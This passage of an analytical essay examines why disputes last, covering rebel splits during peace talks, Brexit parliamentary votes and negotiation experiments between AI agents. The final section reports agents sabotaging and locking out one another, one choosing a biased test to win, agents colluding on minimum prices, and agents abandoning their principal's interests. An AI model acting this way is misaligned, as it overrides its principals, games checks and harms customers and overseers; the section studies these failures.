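An analyst can avoid this mistake with David Cunningham's monthly data by grouping wars by their number of parties in a given month and comparing the share of each group that ends that month. In the example above, wars with four parties would be as likely to end as those with two, so the false effect would disappear.

Monthly data do not rule out every alternative explanation. A government that controls little of its territory may attract new rebel groups and also be unable to defeat existing ones. A month-by-month comparison would then still show that wars with more parties last longer, even though the government's weakness would be causing both the larger number of parties and the longer wars.

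Fighting can also divide movements that were united. According to Duursma and Fliervoet, Kathleen Cunningham's later work with Seymour and Bakke associates the onset of civil war with greater fragmentation. Other studies in their review find that both gains and losses on the battlefield can trigger splits. Part of the correlation between division and being at war could therefore arise because war causes division. This is less of a problem for her finding about the onset of war if she measured the divisions before the fighting began.

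A state's attempts to deal with a movement can also divide the movement. Several studies associate both repression and accommodation with fragmentation, although Fjelde and Nilsson found no evidence that repression has an effect. If a state makes concessions because it expects a war, and the concessions then split the movement, the division will precede the war without having caused it.

### How peace talks split rebel groups

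Negotiations can divide rebels by forcing them to decide what they would accept. The Polisario Front, which fights for an independent Western Sahara, has avoided such divisions by postponing debates about ideology until after independence. A group can hold together for years without ranking all its options, but a draft treaty makes that difficult. Duursma and Fliervoet add that talks often bring a pause in the fighting, which makes it safer for a commander to leave with his troops.

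The Moro rebels in the southern Philippines have repeatedly split over negotiations. The Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF) signed an agreement with the government in 1976, but the war resumed within five months, and dissatisfied members formed new groups, including the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF). Implementation of the 1996 agreement varied from one president to the next, and many MNLF members felt that their leaders had kept the benefits for themselves. Some joined existing rivals, and others founded two new groups. In 2011 the MILF also split, because its leaders were negotiating for autonomy instead of independence.

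A similar split complicates David Cunningham's comparison of Rwanda and Burundi. In May 1998, shortly before peace talks began at Arusha, one faction of a Burundian rebel group broke away and became a separate group, the CNDD-FDD, because the mediator, former Tanzanian president Julius Nyerere, had endorsed the rival faction's leader as the original group's representative. The number of parties in Burundi may have made peace harder, but the peace process added at least one of them.

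To estimate how often this happens, Duursma and Fliervoet examined 1,818 observations from 1975 to 2011, each covering one rebel group's active conflict with a government in one year. They used a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event, to predict whether the group would split. The predicted chance of a split was 0.5% in a year without talks and 3.3% in a year with them, after controlling for the intensity and length of the conflict, foreign involvement, the number of rebel groups and several other factors.

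Governments and rebels do not choose at random when to negotiate, so Duursma and Fliervoet also matched years with talks to otherwise similar years without them. They found matches for 1,085 observations. Talks multiplied the odds of a split by about 6.4 in the full sample and by about 3.3 in the matched one. The smaller estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 8.5. Matching also left some differences between years with and without talks.

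Their evidence is better than a comparison that dates each split by when the splinter group first fought. Of the 53 splits they identified, only 14 happened in the same calendar year that the new group entered the conflict data, and the average gap was 3.4 years. Earlier studies had mostly used the date of entry. One of these, by Olson Lounsbery and Cook (2011), found that mediation roughly doubled the likelihood of splintering. Seymour and colleagues also found a correlation between mediation and fragmentation among ethnic movements, but it disappeared when they controlled for other factors.

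But annual data cannot always show whether a split or the talks came first. If a group splits in March and talks begin in September, the model records both in the same year. Only 29 of the splinter groups in the data broke away during a year of active conflict, so getting the order wrong in a few cases could affect the results.

The order of events also matters for the largest effect that Duursma and Fliervoet found. The predicted chance of a split was highest, at 11.6%, in years when talks continued without an agreement, compared with 2.9% in years when the parties reached one and 0.7% in years without talks. The researchers had expected splits to be most common when talks began or produced an agreement. Slow talks may well divide rebels, but a split can also prevent an agreement. The year then counts as one of continuing talks, so the failure to agree looks like the cause of the split.

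The main estimates suggest that talks could explain only some of the additional parties in long wars. With a 3.3% chance each year, a rebel group that negotiated for ten years would have about a 28% chance of splitting at least once, compared with 5% for a group that never negotiated. If those ten years brought no agreement and the 11.6% figure applied throughout, the chance would be about 71%. Long talks without an agreement might therefore add many parties, but Fjelde and Nilsson's count suggests that most new rebel groups have other origins.

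## Telling inconsistency from other causes, with Brexit as the worked case

To explain why a particular dispute has lasted, an analyst needs to know what each possible cause would lead the parties to do, and then look for behaviour that fits one cause better than the others. Averages over many wars cannot show this. The table below includes an actor that only pretends to be divided, because pretence can look much like real inconsistency.

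| Cause | What the parties would do | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Their demands move closer as facts about strength and resolve come out | Verify the disputed facts and see whether the dispute eases |
| Commitment problem | They refuse terms that they would accept with a guarantee | Add a guarantee without changing the terms |
| Opposed but consistent preferences | Their demands stay the same, and there is no bargaining range | Check whether any offer would meet every party's minimum |
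| Preference inconsistency | An actor rejects terms it had proposed, reopens closed points without new information, or changes its answer with the order of votes or the people in charge | Repeat the same choice with everything else unchanged |
| Feigned division | An actor cites objections at home for as long as they might win concessions | Make a credible final offer and see whether the objections fade |

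Consistent actors sometimes show the signs of inconsistency. A party may reject terms it had proposed because it has since grown stronger. It may reopen a settled point because the consequences of not agreeing have changed. New leaders may want the same things as the old ones but expect a different response from the other side.

Suppose that one in five long disputes involves an inconsistent actor, and that 60% of inconsistent actors and 20% of consistent ones reject their own terms at some point. In 100 long disputes, 12 inconsistent actors and 16 consistent ones would show this sign. Seeing it would therefore raise the probability that an actor is inconsistent from 20% to 43%. A second, independent sign with the same rates would raise it to 69%.

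### Feigned division

Putnam's account of tied hands implies that negotiators can gain by exaggerating the opposition they face at home. In *Deal or no deal*, Fowler (2017) applied his theory to Brexit, Britain's withdrawal from the European Union (EU), shortly before the exit talks began. She pointed out that negotiators have an incentive to narrow the range of agreements their own side will accept.

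According to *Prisoners of their own device* (Martill 2021), two British prime ministers followed this strategy. David Cameron promised a referendum on EU membership partly so that other European leaders would offer better terms to keep Britain in. Those leaders did not believe that British voters would choose to leave, but in June 2016 52% did. His successor, Theresa May, then threatened to leave without an agreement if the EU's terms were poor. EU officials did not believe this threat either, but Brexit supporters in her own party came to favour leaving without a deal. When she returned with a compromise, many of them used her own earlier words against it, calling it a bad deal.

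In January 2019, after Parliament rejected the agreement, May told her party to vote for an amendment that called for replacing part of it. By the table's criteria, a government that votes against terms it has just negotiated shows a sign of inconsistency. Martill reads the vote as another attempt to use hard-liners as leverage, which would make it consistent with May's earlier conduct.

The final-offer test has a mixed result. The EU refused to renegotiate, and the number of Conservative members of Parliament (MPs) voting against the agreement fell from 118 in January to 37 at the end of March. Some of the opposition may therefore have been for show, although MPs could also have changed their votes because they had learned that no better deal was coming. It is harder to explain the remaining 37 votes as a show for the EU.

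Martill's account relies heavily on memoirs and biographies, and a politician whose plan failed has reason to describe a loss of control as a strategy. Other scholars attribute the hardening of opinion to the polarising effect of the referendum. But if Martill is even partly right, feigned and real division can occur in the same case, because a leader can encourage a faction in order to impress the other side and then find that she cannot control it.

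### Fifteen votes without a majority

May's government formally notified the EU in March 2017 that Britain would leave. Article 50 of the EU's treaty gave the two sides two years to negotiate the terms of withdrawal. If they had no agreement by then, Britain would leave without one unless both sides extended the deadline. They reached an agreement in November 2018. Its most disputed part was the "backstop", arrangements to keep the Irish border open that critics feared would tie Britain to EU customs rules indefinitely.

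The agreement with the EU needed the consent of the House of Commons, which made the House, with its 650 members, a veto player within the British side. MPs rejected the agreement three times (Aidt, Grey and Savu 2019, *The Three Meaningful Votes*).

| Vote on the agreement in 2019 | For | Against | Conservatives against | Labour against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 202 | 432 | 118 | 248 |
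| 12 March | 242 | 391 | 78 | 247 |
| 29 March | 286 | 344 | 37 | 243 |

On 25 March, according to the Hansard Society, MPs voted 329 to 302 to take control of the parliamentary timetable and look for an alternative. To find out what a majority would support, they then held non-binding "indicative votes" on eight motions on 27 March and four on 1 April. Giuliani's *Fifteen Votes for an Exit* lists the results, shown here with votes in favour first.

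| Motion | 27 March | 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| A referendum to confirm any deal | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| A customs union with the EU | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| "Common Market 2.0" (single market and a customs arrangement) | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| The Labour Party's plan | 237–307 | – |
| Cancelling Brexit to avoid leaving without a deal | 184–293 | – |
| "Parliamentary supremacy" (a route to cancelling Brexit) | – | 191–292 |
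| Leaving without a deal | 160–400 | – |
| Leaving without a deal but seeking temporary trade preferences | 139–422 | – |
| Single market membership without a customs union | 65–377 | – |

The customs union proposal came closest to passing, losing by three votes on 1 April. The House had rejected its government's deal, every alternative to it and leaving without a deal, so many observers thought it did not know what it wanted.

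### Why the defeats do not prove a cycle

The 15 votes cannot show that a majority had cyclic preferences, because that would take votes between pairs of defined options. MPs voted for or against one motion at a time, and nobody knew what would follow if it failed. On the day of the first eight votes, according to The Hindu, the government was considering another vote on its agreement, and Britain was due to leave on 12 April if MPs neither approved the agreement nor found another way forward. The same day, the president of the European Council asked the European Parliament not to rule out a longer delay.

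The blog Offsetting Behaviour similarly argues that the status quo beat every other option, and an option that wins every comparison cannot be part of a cycle. However, MPs could not rank the status quo as a single outcome. By law it meant leaving without a deal on 12 April, which they had just rejected by 400 votes to 160, so most of them presumably expected something else to happen.

Votes for or against single motions can produce odd results on other subjects too. PoliticsHome's *How to break the Brexit deadlock* reports that MPs voting on House of Lords reform passed no option in 2003 and four in 2007. In 2019, the order of voting could not have caused the defeats within either round, because MPs marked all the motions on one sheet of paper.

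A House can reject every option even if each member has consistent preferences and one option would beat each of the others. Suppose that, of 100 members, 35 most want to remain in the EU, 30 want the deal and 35 want to leave without one. The remain and no-deal groups both rank the deal second, so it would beat each alternative by 65 votes to 35. Members of these two groups value their favourite outcome at 1, the deal at 0.6 and the opposite extreme at 0.

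If the remain and no-deal camps each believe that defeating the deal gives their own favourite a 70% chance, both vote against the deal, and it gets only 30 votes. Motions to remain or to leave without a deal also fail, because the deal's supporters hold out for the deal. The two camps cannot both be right about their chances. If the no-deal camp lowers its estimate to 50%, it switches to the deal, which passes by 65 to 35, even though the camp's preferences have not changed.

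MPs had reason to think that rejecting the agreement would not be final. In *Deal or no Deal*, Martill (2021) argues that May at first had a strong bargaining position, because most MPs feared an exit without a deal, which Article 50 made the likely result of a rejection. She lost this advantage over the next two years as Parliament gained influence over the timetable, it became clear that Britain could cancel its notice unilaterally, and the EU informally accepted a delay. Once the government began repeating the vote, MPs could also expect another chance to approve the same agreement.

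Tactical voting may have defeated motions that had majority support. Giuliani compared each MP's first-round votes on the referendum and the customs union, using a slightly different count of 265 to 271 for the customs union. Fifty-four MPs voted for the referendum but abstained on the customs union, and 34 did the reverse. If all of them had supported both motions, the customs union would have won by 319 to 271 and the referendum by 302 to 295. That is an upper limit, since some may have abstained because they disliked the motion. Even so, a fairly small number of MPs, each protecting a favourite option, could have produced both defeats.

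A 2019 London School of Economics blog post treats Brexit after the referendum as a problem of bargaining rather than of how votes are added up. MPs could vote strategically and had choices beyond voting yes or no. On this view, a voting cycle could have existed but isn't needed to explain the deadlock.

### Tyson's reconstruction of the rankings

To find out whether there was a cycle, an analyst has to estimate how MPs ranked a few specific outcomes. The economist C. J. Tyson attempted this in a 2019 article for VoxEU. He assumed that MPs would eventually have to choose between remaining in the EU, leaving with a specified deal and leaving without one. He inferred their rankings from their votes on six motions, two for each outcome.

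One motion in each pair attracted only strong supporters, and the other attracted weaker ones too. For example, an MP who backed the agreement in January counted as a strong supporter of the deal, and one who backed it only in the third vote counted as a weak supporter. Tyson assumed that MPs preferred an outcome they supported strongly to one they supported weakly, and preferred either to one they did not support.

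These inferences leave many rankings incomplete, and Tyson's example of a three-member parliament shows that the missing rankings can determine whether any option beats both others. From the votes, we can infer only that Alice ranks no deal last and that Bob ranks the deal first. Charlie ranks no deal first, remaining second and the deal last. If Alice ranks the deal first, the deal beats both alternatives. If she ranks remaining first and Bob ranks it second, remaining beats both. If she ranks remaining first but Bob ranks no deal second, a majority prefers remaining to the deal, the deal to no deal, and no deal to remaining.

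In the real House, the largest gap concerned Labour loyalists, including the party's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, who had backed none of the six motions. Tyson left three numbers open:

- *w* is the number of MPs in Corbyn's group who ranked the deal first, no deal second and remaining last.
- *x* is the number in that group and three smaller ones who ranked the deal first, remaining second and no deal last.
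- *y* is the number with the same ranking as in *x* among a group made up largely of Conservative loyalists, including May.

The deal beat no deal by a very large majority, whatever these numbers were. It also beat remaining if *w* + *x* was at least 41. Remaining beat no deal if *w* was no larger than *y*. These two conditions divide the possible values into four regions, and only the region where both conditions fail contains a cycle.

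| | *w* no larger than *y* | *w* larger than *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *w* + *x* at least 41 | The deal beats both | The deal beats both |
| *w* + *x* at most 40 | Remaining beats both | Cycle |

The four regions need not be equally likely, because some values of the three numbers are more plausible than others. In the cyclical region, *w* is at most 40, so *y* is at most 39. A cycle would also have required more Labour loyalists who preferred no deal to remaining than Conservative loyalists who preferred remaining to no deal. This seems unlikely, since nearly all Labour MPs had campaigned to remain in 2016, although some later felt bound by the referendum. Tyson, however, considers a cycle a distinct possibility.

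As mentioned earlier, Kaye suggested that the public might prefer the deal to remaining, remaining to no deal, and no deal to the deal. Tyson found that MPs preferred the deal to no deal, so if the House had a cycle, it must have run in the other direction. But Kaye was considering a referendum, and voters could have had a cycle that MPs did not.

The reconstruction infers preferences from votes, which is a weakness, especially for the groups whose preferences it leaves uncertain. Party managers pressed MPs to support the party line on the agreement, and Giuliani notes that cabinet ministers had instructions to abstain on the indicative votes. A minister's failure to support remaining or leaving without a deal is therefore weak evidence of how she ranked the two. Tyson acknowledges that his method is rudimentary, but he expects the general pattern to hold even if he is wrong about many individual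 MPs.

The result about the deal and no deal is the most secure, because it holds for every value of *w*, *x* and *y*. It also implies that when MPs rejected the deal three times, most did not believe they were choosing to leave without a deal.

### Why members rebelled

If MPs' preferences were unstable, their votes should be hard to predict from their interests and earlier views. Aidt and colleagues found that Conservative votes on the agreement were fairly predictable. None of the 93 Conservatives with government posts who took part in the votes rebelled. Among backbenchers, who hold no government post, those who had campaigned to remain in 2016 were almost 40 percentage points more likely to support the agreement than those who had campaigned to leave. MPs were about 17 points less likely to support it if their constituency's Leave vote was one standard deviation higher. MPs with career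 prospects under May were about 20 points more likely to support her.

People who wanted to leave the EU could consistently vote against an agreement for leaving it if they expected a cleaner break after its defeat. A change in that expectation could also explain why 81 of the 118 Conservative rebels had switched sides by the third vote, as the government increasingly warned them that Brexit might not happen at all.

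Some MPs may also have changed their votes because the leadership was about to change. Two days before the third vote, May promised to step down before the next stage of negotiations, and The Hindu reported that several Conservatives, notably Boris Johnson, then agreed to support her deal. The deal left much of the future relationship with the EU undecided, so it was more attractive to them if a new leader would negotiate the rest. The promise made the deal riskier for a Labour MP who wanted close ties with the EU. Aidt and colleagues also report suggestive evidence that the hope of a post in a future government influenced Conservative votes.

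The indicative votes show a similar pattern. Giuliani found that MPs from constituencies with more Leave voters took harder positions on Brexit, even after he controlled for party. Their positions were also related to the constituency's share of graduates and manufacturing workers in the 2011 census. These constituency characteristics change slowly, so they are more likely to produce stable demands than erratic ones. Conservative MPs also had an electoral reason to be stubborn, because those who had been open to several softer options did worse in the next election.

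These correlations across MPs cannot rule out a cycle in the House as a whole. Consistent members can produce a cycle if they judge the options on more than one scale, and Giuliani needed two to describe the votes. Support for a softer or harder exit accounted for 73% of the variation, and support for the government and its agreement accounted for another 15%. A moderate MP could also vote against both a no-deal exit and cancelling Brexit without contradicting herself, and her votes would still help the House reject every option.

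### Who gained from the deadlock

*Why Was There a Hard Brexit?* (Quinn, Allen and Bartle, 2024) attributes the outcome to how British governments assemble majorities. A government usually seeks votes from its own party because it cannot rely on the opposition, which gives an organised faction within that party great leverage. Most MPs opposed a hard Brexit, but the final agreement was closer to what 28 Eurosceptic Conservatives wanted than to what any other party or faction wanted.

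Those 28 were among the 37 Conservatives who voted against the agreement on 29 March. If all 28 had switched, May would still have lost by two votes, 314 to 316. She needed 30 of the 37 to switch, or help from the opposition. The faction could not defeat her alone, but it was large enough to make it almost impossible for her to get a majority from within her own party.

These Eurosceptics did better by waiting than they would have by accepting the agreement in January. By the standard set at the start, the deadlock was wasteful only if the other factions could have offered them something better than what they could expect from holding out. Nobody has shown that such an offer existed. The delay may have harmed the country and still have been a sensible choice for the faction that helped cause it.

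### What the December election can and cannot explain

Johnson became prime minister in July 2019 and negotiated changes to the arrangements for Ireland. On 22 October, MPs approved his agreement in principle by 329 votes to 299 but rejected his timetable for passing it. He then secured an election for 12 December. The Conservatives won 365 seats, up from 317 in 2017, and on 20 December the new House approved the agreement in principle by 358 votes to 234. Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020.

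The simplest explanation is that voters replaced enough of the agreement's opponents for it to pass, which fits a House of factions with opposed but consistent preferences. But the election cannot explain how an agreement first won a majority, because that happened in October, before the membership changed. It is uncertain whether the October House would have passed the agreement in the end, since some MPs who supported it then intended to amend it heavily later.

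Martill stresses that support for the agreement varied greatly between May's and Johnson's governments while its contents stayed fairly stable. He takes this as evidence that the alternatives to the agreement mattered more than its terms. The October vote fits his account only partly. MPs had passed a law in September to prevent an exit without a deal, so the threat of one should have been weaker than in March, unless they doubted that Johnson would obey the law. The change to the backstop may also have mattered more than Martill allows, because it removed the arrangement that many Eurosceptics distrusted most. We would expect such a change to win them over if they had opposed the agreement because of a commitment problem, but also if they simply preferred looser ties with the EU.

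Private information could also explain part of the result. The election showed there would be no majority for another referendum, so MPs who had hoped to remain in the EU had less reason to hold out.

A cycle is also compatible with what happened. In Tyson's cyclical region, leaving without a deal can win only while remaining is still an option, because it loses to the deal in a direct contest. The election in effect removed the option of remaining, and the deal then passed. But the deal also beats leaving without one in the other three regions, so its passage does not show which region the House had been in. The events of 2019 are consistent with Lord's (2018) warning that no approach to Brexit had a stable majority and that whoever controlled the order of the options could therefore decide the outcome, but they do not confirm it.

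Britain's answer changed with the people in charge, which is one of the signs of inconsistency in the table. But the leader, the agreement, the likely alternative and eventually the membership of the House of Commons all changed within a few months, so the votes cannot isolate the effect of any one change. The evidence best fits stable factions that disagreed about what should happen and misjudged, or gambled on, what would follow a defeat. A preference cycle is possible, but the 15 votes can be explained without one.

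### Evidence that would decide between the causes

The best evidence of a cycle would be a record of how every MP ranked the three outcomes on the same day, with an agreed default if none passed. A ranked ballot, which some MPs proposed at the time, would have come close to this, although MPs could have misreported their preferences for tactical reasons. Interviews, diaries or the party managers' private counts might still provide the missing evidence.

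If records showed that at least 41 MPs in Corbyn's group and the three smaller ones ranked the deal first, Tyson's model would rule out a cycle, so an analyst would not need records for all 650 members. If there were fewer than 41, the analyst would have to compare how many Labour loyalists preferred no deal to remaining and how many Conservative loyalists preferred remaining to no deal.

A researcher could separate changes of preference from changes of expectation by studying the 81 Conservative MPs who switched sides between January and the end of March. She would need to know how each MP ranked the three outcomes at both dates, and what each expected to happen if the agreement failed. An MP whose ranking stayed the same while their expectations changed was consistent throughout. If an MP's ranking changed while their expectations did not, and they had learned nothing else that mattered,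 the switch would be evidence of inconsistency.

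## Disputes between AI agents

Researchers can have two AI agents repeat the same negotiation hundreds of times while changing a single instruction, which they cannot do with the Brexit votes. Even so, nobody seems to have traced a failed negotiation between AI agents to inconsistent preferences inside one of them, and the failures with known causes have other explanations. When researchers did see an agent's goals waver during a negotiation, the agents still reached a deal, sometimes on poor terms.

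### Failures between consistent agents

Two agents can fail to cooperate because they have different ideas of a fair deal. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) used rewards to train small neural networks separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies each built their own negotiator. In the simplest game, the two agents score 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. An agent trained to maximise the total picks the first option, and an agent trained to avoid inequality picks the second. If neither gives way, they score nothing in every round, although agreeing on either option would be better for both.

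In a harder game, the agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Some coins required both agents to cooperate but benefited one more than the other. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0, for a failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best outcome by either standard of fairness. Two agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that both avoided inequality scored 0.95. A pair with one agent of each kind scored only 0.12. When the two agents swapped standards, the pair scored 0.92, probably because the agent that gained less was then the one that maximised the total regardless of inequality. Some agents also mistook the other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

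Every agent in these pairs had a fixed goal, so the failures are cases of the miscoordination described in the first section. Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch to the other side's standard. Replacing one agent in the worst pair with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent they replaced. A flexible agent switches in response to what it learns about its opponent, so its preferences are not time-inconsistent in the sense used here, even though it would seem to an observer to change its mind halfway through the game. But an opponent can exploit this flexibility by never switching.

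Older negotiating programs could deadlock for a simpler reason. In *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019), a program that plans by simulating possible continuations negotiated forever with Nice Tit-for-Tat, a program that responds to the other side's moves in kind, because there was no deadline to make either of them accept. Since delay carried no penalty, this was not a persistent conflict as defined earlier, but it shows that talks can be endless even when neither side's preferences change.

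Telling two language models to be aggressive is often enough to prevent them from agreeing. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B divide road space between self-driving cars and human drivers. In each round, both agents announced the share they wanted, and they had a deal once the shares totaled no more than the whole road. If they had not agreed after five rounds, each side got a share proportional to its traffic. The researchers ran 1,080 trials, varying the traffic, the agents' instructions and whether the agents received general information about traffic and safety.

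When both agents had that information and instructions to get as much road as possible, they agreed in 32% of trials. When both had instructions to be fair, they agreed in 99%, usually in the first round. Aggressive agents agreed least often when the two sides had equal traffic (one of 15 trials).

By the researchers' scoring, these deadlocks were wasteful. Each round of delay reduced the value of a share by 10%, so half the road after five rounds was worth 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an equal split in the first round. However, the agents' stated objective was to get as much road as possible, with no mention of delay. An agent that took this literally lost nothing by holding out, since the default gave it half the road.

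The five-round limit also makes it hard to tell how long the deadlocks would have lasted. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) suggests that more time might not have helped much. In 100 simulated legal disputes, allowing more turns raised the success rate only slightly. With both DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Plus, a competitive style lowered the success rate and raised the risk of litigation.

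### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more serious conflict. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite one program. Each copy had instructions to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

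All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, and in many runs one agent ended the dispute by locking the others out. In other runs, all but one agent gave up, or all three agreed to a truce. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent first locked the others out and then undid the lockout.

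Each agent had one clear task, so the conflict did not require inconsistent preferences inside any of them. Part of the conflict is more consistent with private information, since the agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility and some stopped fighting once they had explained their tasks to one another. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals.

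The program could end up in only one language, so explaining the tasks could not make them compatible. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test the three versions and keep the fastest. This resembles the lottery over an indivisible prize in the first section, except that each agent could try to influence the odds. In one run, the agent working in the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version. Its version won, and the other agents handed over the program, although nothing in the agreement forced them to.

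The agents represented separate parties if their instructions came from three customers, but acted like factions of one company if that company gave all the instructions. Agents that stopped and asked a human to decide were, in effect, returning the problem to its source.

Opposed interests did not always lead to conflict in Anthropic's tests. In a pricing game, three to eight agents competed to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

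### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent might also miss a deal because it misjudges the other side's preferences. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models learn and use these preferences. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, covering ten terms such as price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had its own fixed weights for the terms. In some trials, one or both also received a ranked summary of what mattered to the other. Each condition had 100 trials, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

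The table shows the results for Qwen3. A score of 0 is as bad as walking away, and 1 is the agent's ideal contract.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers did worse when they knew what buyers wanted. They identified the buyers' priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but used this knowledge to please the buyers without asking for enough in return. For example, sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior got no higher price than sellers that did not.

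In 123 trials involving sedans, the agents' final price closely followed the first price either side proposed, but was only weakly related to how much the buyer or seller cared about price. Two pairs with the same preferences could therefore settle on different prices because one pair started higher. The agents may not have consistently followed the preferences they were given, but a consistent buyer might also respond to a high opening price, since it can be evidence of what the seller will accept. In either case, the opening price mainly affected the terms of the deal.

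The failures to agree were wasteful because Cosentino and colleagues made walking away worth as much to each agent as the worst contract it could sign, so almost any contract was better for both sides than none. The failure rates alone are not enough to identify the cause, and they varied a good deal by chance. When neither agent had extra information, 13% of negotiations failed in one experiment and 5% in another with the same design.

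The second experiment found a small effect that is hard to interpret. Before each offer, agents had to state what they would give up and what they wanted in return. When both agents knew the other's priorities, the failure rate was 20% with this rule and 13% without it. With 100 trials in each condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The rule also did not make the agreements more efficient.

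Some apparent failures are measurement errors. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested message rules designed for Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different developers delegate tasks and negotiate. Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preferences. Their combined gain would be largest if each took all of its preferred good, and an equal split of both goods would produce 75% of that.

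In ordinary conversation, Llama 3.1 8B agents reached agreement in 27 of 30 trials and Llama 4 Scout agents in 28 of 30. With structured messages, agents using either model agreed in every trial. The researchers read the three failed Llama 3.1 conversations. In two, the agents had agreed, but the software had not recognised the wording. In the third, an agent proposed new terms and accepted them itself in the same message. Of the three failures, this was the closest to inconsistency, but it looks more like a turn-taking error than a change in the agent's preferences.

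Conversations that ended in agreement produced about 76% of the possible gains, little more than an equal split would have. Structured messages raised this to about 83% for Llama 4 Scout but hardly changed it for Llama 3.1. When software also checked each message against the rules, Llama 3.1 still reached only 78%.

Albayaydh and Zhao also asked three agents to divide five tasks. All three had to approve exactly the same division within six rounds, and they did so in only one of 24 trials. This result doesn't clearly support the argument that more vetoes make agreement harder, because the researchers found a flaw in the test's design and suspect that the strict message format and the small model contributed to the failures.

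An agent's behaviour can also vary without affecting the outcome. In an auction, Albayaydh and Zhao told one agent that an item was worth 90 to it. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so the agent had no reason to bid anything other than 90. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 all 30 times, whereas Llama 3.1 bid between 75 and 100. The agent still won every time, because the next bidder valued the item at only 65.

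### Goals that change during the talks

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that an agent's goals can change during a conversation. In more than 2,500 conversations across 66 combinations of models and tasks, customer agents dealt with seller agents to book hotels, buy cars and order supplies. Sometimes an agent dropped its own role and began to speak or act like the other side. For example, a customer agent might promote the hotel's more expensive package and then buy it. Depending on the model and the task, this happened in 5% to 70% of completed conversations. Models that reason at length before answering did it nearly as often as others.

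An agent that begins as a customer and ends up pursuing the seller's goals behaves as if it had time-inconsistent preferences. Yet 93% of all conversations ended in a transaction, including many in which an agent had dropped its role. These cases are evidence against the claim that inconsistency is enough to cause lasting conflict. They also show that inconsistency can affect the terms of a deal, since some customers accepted worse deals than they should have.

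The study cannot show whether such changes make failure more or less likely, because it looked for them only in completed conversations. Comparing long and short conversations would not help either. Agents usually dropped their roles after seven or more turns, so the comparison would have the same flaw as counting the parties in long civil wars.

Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026) argue in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* that language models with opposed goals drift into agreements that satisfy neither side, because a prompt holds them to a goal less firmly than a reward does. If so, weakly held goals might shorten disputes but lead to worse agreements. However, Liss and colleagues took the claim about drift from earlier work by Chuang and colleagues and did not test it separately.

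Simulations by Liss and colleagues give the argument mixed support. An agent representing a financial website tried to persuade another agent, playing a visitor, to speak to an adviser. When the site agent was guided only by a prompt, about 1% of visitors of two types agreed, compared with at least 90% of four other types. The measure excluded visitors who agreed politely but remained reluctant, so it may miss some of the empty agreements the argument predicts. In other conversations, the site agent kept repeating an offer the visitor had already declined. Liss and colleagues call the failure of empty agreement "Sycophantic Collapse" and that of repeated offers "Stagnant Loop".

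The traffic experiment shows a similar trade-off between speed and terms. Pairs of fair-minded agents almost always agreed, but in about a quarter of trials they conceded so much that part of the road went unused. Pairs of aggressive agents wasted road space in only one of their 43 agreements, but they agreed so rarely that the fair-minded pairs still reached more than twice as many efficient deals. This is evidence about soft demands rather than inconsistency, because a wish to be fair is a consistent preference.

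Another result from that experiment comes closer to a conflict inside one agent. When only the human drivers' agent was instructed to be fair, the pair agreed in 70% of trials without the traffic and safety information and in 55% with it. The talks also took longer with the information, averaging 2.82 rounds instead of 2.24. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the safety information conflicted with the agent's aim to be fair, because the agent used human reaction times and the need for larger gaps to justify asking for more road.

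But the agent may have concluded that a fair share for human drivers was larger. That would make it a tougher negotiator with consistent preferences. When the self-driving cars' agent was the fair one, the information lowered agreement only from 86% of trials to 84%. This fits the simpler explanation, since the information gave only human drivers a reason to ask for more space. The researchers could check this by having the agent choose repeatedly between the same two divisions.

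### An experiment on consistency itself

No published experiment appears to vary the consistency of a single AI agent's preferences and measure how often or for how long it fails to reach agreement with others. The closest tests use teams of negotiating programs. *Studying the impact of negotiation environments on negotiation teams' performance* (2016) varied how similar the members' preferences were and how the team made decisions. Teams generally needed the fewest rounds when one representative decided and the most when every member had to agree. If the opponent conceded very little, all the decision rules did equally badly. *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) compared teams at three levels of disagreement against the same set of scripted opponents. But each member of these teams had consistent preferences.

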